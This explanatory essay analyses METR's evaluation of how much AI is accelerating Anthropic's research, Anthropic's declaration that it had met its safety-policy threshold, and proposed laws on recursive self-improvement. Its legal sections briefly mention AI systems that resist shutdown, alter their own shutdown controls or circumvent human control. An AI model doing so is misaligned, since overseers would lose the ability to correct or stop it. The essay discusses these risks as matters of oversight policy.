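METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny gives the team's size as about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, headcounts, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

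They also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders usually date a model by its release, which doesn't work for a model the company never releases. With the internal dates, an evaluator can put every model on one timeline and see how long a model had been helping with research before the public heard of it.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't get to, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic's records. Any mistake in how the company ran its tests could have carried over into METR's estimate.

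Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The informal reports of a twelvefold gain in productivity came from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

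Anthropic described METR's access as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did, and thought they should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Still, Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

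METR also reviewed another part of the August report under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested only minor changes and redacted nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic redacted far more, predictably, because METR had seen far more that was secret. A review with no redactions is therefore not necessarily more informative than a redacted one.

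### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

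These gaps affect some parts of Anthropic's threshold more than others. The public can see a fair amount of the evidence that progress has sped up, including METR's analysis of benchmark scores. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, but METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI are redacted. Finally, the threshold requires that further acceleration seem likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

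Outsiders can try to work around the redactions, but they have to use assumptions in place of the missing data, as Tadepalli did in late November for Anthropic's experiment chips.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If it has found ways to do research faster, publishing them would help its competitors speed up too, the outcome that people worried about acceleration most want to avoid. But this reason applies to some of the redacted material more than the rest. A description of a training method could save a competitor months of work, whereas a competitor who read a forecast that next year's model will reach a certain score would learn what is possible but not how to do it. A company might also want to keep such a forecast private for ordinary business reasons, particularly just before it sells shares.

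Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's assessment on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

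Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the assessment would not exist without them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full report. This would address the concern about competitors if the legislators kept the report confidential.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its assessment. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a share offering. Such filings include a section on risks to the business. Investors can sue over misleading statements or important omissions, so companies have reason to be careful and to warn of too much rather than too little. However, the cover states that no regulator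 has evaluated the document's accuracy.

In the October 26 version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates the passage, shows that Anthropic based this warning on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next generation of models.

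METR published its two reports on November 5. One, an assessment of the pace in October, put it at around double the earlier rate. The other reviewed the August Risk Report and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned toward thinking it had not. On November 6, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She called METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

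On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

A day later, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, but kept the statement that it was still assessing the data. It was also evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

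### Why these statements don't contradict each other

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the dates. METR's review covered models from July 15, while Cotra judged the pace in October. If progress was speeding up, the threshold could easily have been unmet in July and met by October. METR's two views about July are also compatible, because someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% can call it plausible and still lean against it.

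The system card was about a single model, while the filing of November 10 was about the company's pace of progress, which depends on a series of models, including ones that don't exist yet. A company may expect its next few models to arrive at double the old pace even though its latest release falls well short of replacing anyone.

The November 2 and November 10 statements are the hardest to reconcile. Both relied on expectations about future models, but on November 2 Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said it had met it. Under the policy, a company that firmly expects to reach double the old pace soon has already satisfied that part of the test. Because "may" is weaker than "expect", the November 2 statement was consistent with the policy, but it differed from the November 10 statement only in how confident Anthropic was.

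It isn't clear what raised Anthropic's confidence in those eight days. METR's reports came out during that time, but Anthropic had the right to redact them before publication, so it had probably seen the conclusions earlier. Anthropic may have had new results from a model in training, or it may have decided that "may imminently" was too weak a warning to give investors.

### Checking a forecast

An evaluator can check a claim about past progress by refitting the trend to the benchmark scores and seeing whether the ratio holds, but with a forecast there is nothing to measure yet. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some information, including forecasts for future models.

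An evaluator with good access could still compare Anthropic's earlier forecasts with how the models they covered turned out, and check whether the latest forecast used the same method. METR saw some forecasts, so it could have done part of this, but its access ended on October 29, twelve days before Anthropic filed the determination.

Waiting for the future models doesn't fully solve the problem, because outsiders can't tell from the outcome when the company first expected a doubling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's forecasters put the chance of a doubling at 35% in July, 55% in September and 75% in November. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the company met that condition in September but declared it in November, two months late. If the next models then arrive at 2.4 times the old pace, the forecast will look good, and outsiders won't know that the condition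 was met in September. If they arrive at 1.6 times the old pace, the company can reasonably say it was being cautious.

A late declaration is more dangerous than an early one, because an early one mostly means that some safeguards arrive sooner than necessary. Outsiders can't verify the November declaration, but it matters more that they can't check whether Anthropic should have made it earlier. Dated forecasts would help. Anthropic could give each forecast to an evaluator when it is made, and the evaluator could publish the forecasts once they no longer help competitors.

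The table shows how far METR and the public could check the main claims.

| Claim | Could METR check it? | Could the public? |
|---|---|---|
| In July, AI had sped up research by less than a factor of 2 | Largely, from the private report | Hardly, until METR published the 1.97 |
| By October, models were improving about twice as fast | Largely, but from scores that Anthropic supplied | Partly, from released models |
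| AI caused most of the speed-up | By judgment, from records and interviews | No, since METR's reasons are redacted |
| Mythos 5.2 can't replace the research staff | Partly, by testing it | Partly, by testing it |
| Future models justify declaring the threshold met | It saw some forecasts, before the determination | No |

### The people who decide

Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish. McCandlish had written that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and within days the company declared the threshold met. The two statements are consistent, since a person can be sure enough to declare a threshold met without knowing the exact speedup. But they show how much the outcome depended on the degree of certainty the two men required.

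Both are co-founders of a company that was about to sell shares. According to the registration statement, Anthropic's seven co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board, so it could pressure a chief executive who it thought was ignoring the evidence. To do that, it would need to know the evidence and be willing to use a fairly drastic power over a disagreement about a benchmark trend.

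METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions but no say in Anthropic's determination. It could tell the public in November that the threshold might have been crossed in July, and Anthropic could still disagree.

### Did the threshold work?

On a favorable reading, the threshold did what its defenders wanted. Anthropic declared it met while researchers were still arguing about the measurements, rather than waiting for a model that had clearly crossed it. Anthropic had also given access to an evaluator who later published a less reassuring number than the company had given in August. And it made the declaration shortly before a share offering that could have been the largest ever, when a warning that its research might become hard for people to understand and control could have put off investors.

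The declaration isn't strong evidence that Anthropic's safety policy overcame its self-interest, because it's unclear whether the company stood to lose by making it. IT之家 mentions the skeptics' view that a prospectus is partly publicity, and that a company may gain from suggesting that its AI will soon improve itself. Investors might well pay more for a company whose research is getting faster. Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the risk, whatever its safety policy required.

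On the unfavorable reading, the threshold failed because Anthropic chose when to declare it met. The best evidence for this is from August, when Anthropic already had a central estimate just under 2, thought AI was helping to sustain the faster pace, and had a policy that allowed it to act on a forecast. Even if the true figure in July was only 1.8, the pace had to rise by just 11% to reach 2. A company that looked a few months ahead could have made much the same determination in August.

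Anthropic could reply that it suspected its estimate was too high and didn't know whether the trend would continue. Those doubts were reasonable, and most of METR's relevant researchers leaned the same way. But similar doubts remained in November, when METR's range for the pace still ran from about 1.3 to 3. The policy left Anthropic free to withhold a declaration in August and make one in November despite such doubts.

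If Anthropic did cross the threshold by July 15, it took nearly four months to declare it. In that time, it would have made progress that previously took nearly eight months. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so the delay probably did little harm. The same delay would matter more if the next stage of acceleration were faster.

What happened in November doesn't show which reading is right, because Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met and lost little by doing so. A harder test would be whether a company with the same evidence would declare the threshold met if it then had to stop work on its next model.

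### What the determination set in motion

Anthropic didn't publicize the determination much. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration, and it wrote in the filing that further reports would follow.

Anthropic had already begun much of the work its policy plans for this stage. The central logs of AI development work are most relevant to the risk, which Anthropic described in the filing, that the company could lose track of what its AI systems are doing as they take over more of the research.

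The rule on automatic outside review may not have applied right away, because it covers only heavily redacted Risk Reports on a model past the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models and didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, so the rule may not yet have covered any model. In that case, a company could declare the threshold met without needing an outside review until it designated a particular model as past it. Anthropic was already going further than the rule required. Besides METR, it was working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. But it could end those arrangements more easily than it could ignore a rule in its own policy.

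The determination bears more clearly on Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is well ahead. That promise covers a company that "will soon have" a model past the threshold, which is roughly what Anthropic now expected of itself, but only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic could hardly have had such evidence, because OpenAI had described in September how AI was accelerating its research.

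Anthropic may change the policy again. In the November 2 filing, it wrote that it didn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a revision that would keep people in control of frontier development. Such a rule would restrict how Anthropic does its research, regardless of how fast the research moves, and an evaluator could check compliance by looking at who approved each step.

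## Whether the law could use such a threshold

Anthropic itself would interpret a rule about human control, as it does the rest of its policy. A law has to work even when a company disputes in court what the words mean. If a regulator acts because AI has "substantially" sped up a developer's research, the developer, which holds most of the evidence, can argue that the speed-up was only 1.6-fold, that new chips caused it, and that 1.6 isn't substantial.

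American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much. The Court did not generally object to applying a word like "substantial" to what somebody actually did. On that reasoning, a criminal ban tied to a measured pace of research would be safer from a vagueness challenge than one that made judges imagine how fast the same company would move without AI. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses.

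None of the laws, codes and proposals discussed here uses a multiple of the pace of progress.

### Laws and codes that rely on the company's own thresholds

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by its results, and faster AI research is not one of them. The results it lists include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident in which a model helps make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

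The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. If a company included a doubling threshold in its framework, the state could in principle enforce it, but only as the company had worded it, including any qualifier such as "if we determine". The company could also amend the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days, or keep an awkward threshold in a separate voluntary policy.

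The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for large-scale risks. For each such risk, the company sets measurable tiers and decides which are acceptable, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. The tiers must be based on what models can do, so a threshold based on the pace of progress could at most supplement them.

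### A ban that may cover today's models

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

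The bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

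Reason objects that this would outlaw models that leading companies already have. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The ban also covers possessing a system and using it inside a company, and someone could commit a crime through recklessness alone.

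The bill's scope depends on how much of the research a system has to automate. If any part is enough, an old program that runs experiments overnight might qualify. If the system has to automate the whole process, Anthropic's models were still outside the ban in August, when they did none of the company's research fully autonomously. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor, so a prosecutor couldn't rely on the broad reading.

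The sponsors could reply that the bill is supposed to affect today's leading companies, since it would pause their most advanced work. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing them. Removal may work for a tendency to resist shutdown, but it would be much harder for research ability, which consists largely of the coding and analysis skills that customers pay for.

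This reply answers the charge that the sponsors included current models by accident, but a company trying to obey the law would still need to know which models it could keep. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless Congress passes it within weeks. Democrats will then control both houses, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly.

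### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Casar also wants a narrower law. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and he later said a "skinny bill" with such a ban might win Republican support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the narrower law would still need a definition.

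People use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. Anthropic reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) similarly applies the term only when AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human in the loop, and places today's companies one stage earlier. The policy analyst Dean Ball uses it for something much closer to current practice. His February 2026 FAI essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, is about companies automating large fractions of their research, which he expected to expand their effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

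A ban based on the strict meaning would probably not affect any company yet, while a ban on automating large fractions of research would affect all the leading companies.

By November, people were discussing what to call the process. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's findings, included a new post by Ball on the name and how to approach the process. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, and progress is accelerating in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years' worth of progress. A forecaster could reasonably use this description, but a court would find it very hard to apply because it would have to predict that progress before deciding whether a company had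 broken the law.

The word "self" is also unclear, and Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what it refers to. When Claude writes code to train the next Claude, it is helping a company build a different model, usually with a person approving the result, rather than altering itself. A developer accused of running a self-improving model could therefore argue that the model doesn't improve itself.

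Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would face the same argument. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their core objectives or shutdown controls on their own. But the ban would last only until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. A broad definition does less harm when a company can apply for permission than when its staff must stop work or risk prison.

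A 2025 Senate bill describes some of the feared abilities without relying on the label. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would set up a federal program to assess, among other things, systems that could modify themselves to circumvent human control. This wording is narrower, but it would not cover a model that made research ten times as fast while staying under human control.

### A speed limit that doesn't measure speed

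The legal "speed limit" that Amodei proposes wouldn't require anyone to measure the pace of progress. According to Parekh, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which still lets staff use the model for safety and security work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finishes a much better model every 120 days, and that each model makes research 1.3 times as fast as the previous one did. While the company waits to use a new model, it can keep using the older one, so it loses only the extra speed. A 14-day wait for each model would reduce its progress by about 3%, a 60-day wait by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by about 17%.

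The wait would matter more if AI models helped build their successors faster. With a 60-day wait, a series of models in which each helps to build the next could grow by at most six models a year, however good the models became. With a 14-day wait, it could grow by up to 26.

This is much easier to check than a doubling, because an auditor could look at the logs to see when staff first used a model and for what. But somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly more capable", and a company could release many small improvements that each fall short. Safety and capabilities research also overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it a better researcher.

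Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, made a suggestion that doesn't even require deciding how much better a model is. The company with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. The suggestion assumes that the frontier would then stop advancing. That seems wrong, because the second-placed company could use the better model to overtake the first.

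Amodei's other principles would give outsiders more power. Government or licensed testers could block a release or further internal training, and capability thresholds would stop models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

| Text | How it would handle AI that speeds up AI research | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's own thresholds, with a duty to disclose them | The company; the attorney general can enforce its framework |
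| EU Code of Practice | A list of capabilities to consider, and the company's own tiers | The company, under the AI Office |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A list of banned capabilities | A new department and the courts |
| Casar's narrower ban | Not yet defined | Not yet specified |
| Khanna's planned bill | A ban on self-improving models without approval | A new agency |
| Amodei's principles | A waiting period, capability thresholds and risk assessments | Government or licensed testers |

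### What a legal doubling threshold would need

If Congress wanted a doubling threshold anyway, it would have to name a metric. Anthropic's internal index would be a poor choice, because the company controls most of the tests. A public body would need to maintain its own index, with secret questions that it replaced as models improved. Parekh reports that Amodei has praised OpenAI's new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. That metric might be harder to saturate than a set of exam questions, but lawmakers would still have to decide how large an improvement in prediction counts as a doubled pace.

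The law would have to state the baseline as a number. Suppose the public index behaved like Anthropic's, which rose about 15.5 points a year before November 2025. The threshold would then be double that, or 31 points a year. The law would also need to specify a measuring period, because a leap like Mythos Preview's, 5.8 points above the trend, would cross the threshold when measured over three months but not over six. The gain over three months would be 9.7 points against a limit of about 7.8, and over six months it would be 13.6 against 15.5.

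AI laws already use fixed numerical thresholds. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. A developer can count operations without estimating what would have happened if it had acted differently. These thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve, but the EU's is only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

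A rebuttable presumption could handle the hardest part of an acceleration threshold, which is showing that AI caused the acceleration. Once the index passed the threshold, the law could presume that AI was responsible and let the developer try to prove that chips or extra staff were. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof because it has the records. Some companies would have to defend themselves merely because they had bought a lot of chips, but this drawback is tolerable if the first consequence is an audit.

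The regulator would also need scores for unreleased models, because a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by not releasing its best model. Khanna's bill would put independent auditors inside every frontier company, reporting directly to the agency. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank supervisors. Either arrangement could give the regulator evidence that the public can't see, without relying on the company to volunteer access.

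Finally, Congress would have to say clearly that an agency makes the decision. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. If Congress wrote only "greatly accelerate", judges would eventually decide what that meant. A lawsuit can easily take 18 months, and in that time a company working at twice its old pace would make what used to be three years of progress.

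### Requiring companies to report the figures

Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by requiring companies to report the underlying figures instead of setting a threshold. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists seven categories of policy ideas on recursive self-improvement. The first is transparency about automated AI research, and the second is improving the government's ability to understand and respond. A reporting law would also need the second, because the reports are of little use if nobody in government can interpret them.

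SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state could require them to include research figures.

A law using such a threshold would have to require frequent reports. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that AI led 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026 and 26% in August. A company that filed only once a year, in March, would have reported the 1% and not updated it until the following March.

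Companies would also need to report several figures together. Willison describes a chart of OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher. Spending stayed between about $150 and $165 from June into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that it rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If companies had to report when staff first used each model, he wouldn't have needed to guess. Even then, the chart wouldn't show how much more research the extra money bought.

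A reporting duty is easier to enforce than a vague threshold. If a company reports that AI led 10% of its research and its own records show 26%, a regulator can prove the figure false. The regulator would struggle to disprove a claim that progress had not "substantially" accelerated. The law would still have to define terms such as "led", or each company would count differently. And if companies expected lawmakers to set a threshold later, they would have a reason to understate their figures from the start.

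Reporting alone wouldn't oblige a company to act. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring an outside audit whenever any reported figure changes by a large enough amount, such as a tenfold rise within six months. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% would have triggered an audit, and the auditors could have started work without first settling whether AI had doubled the pace of research.
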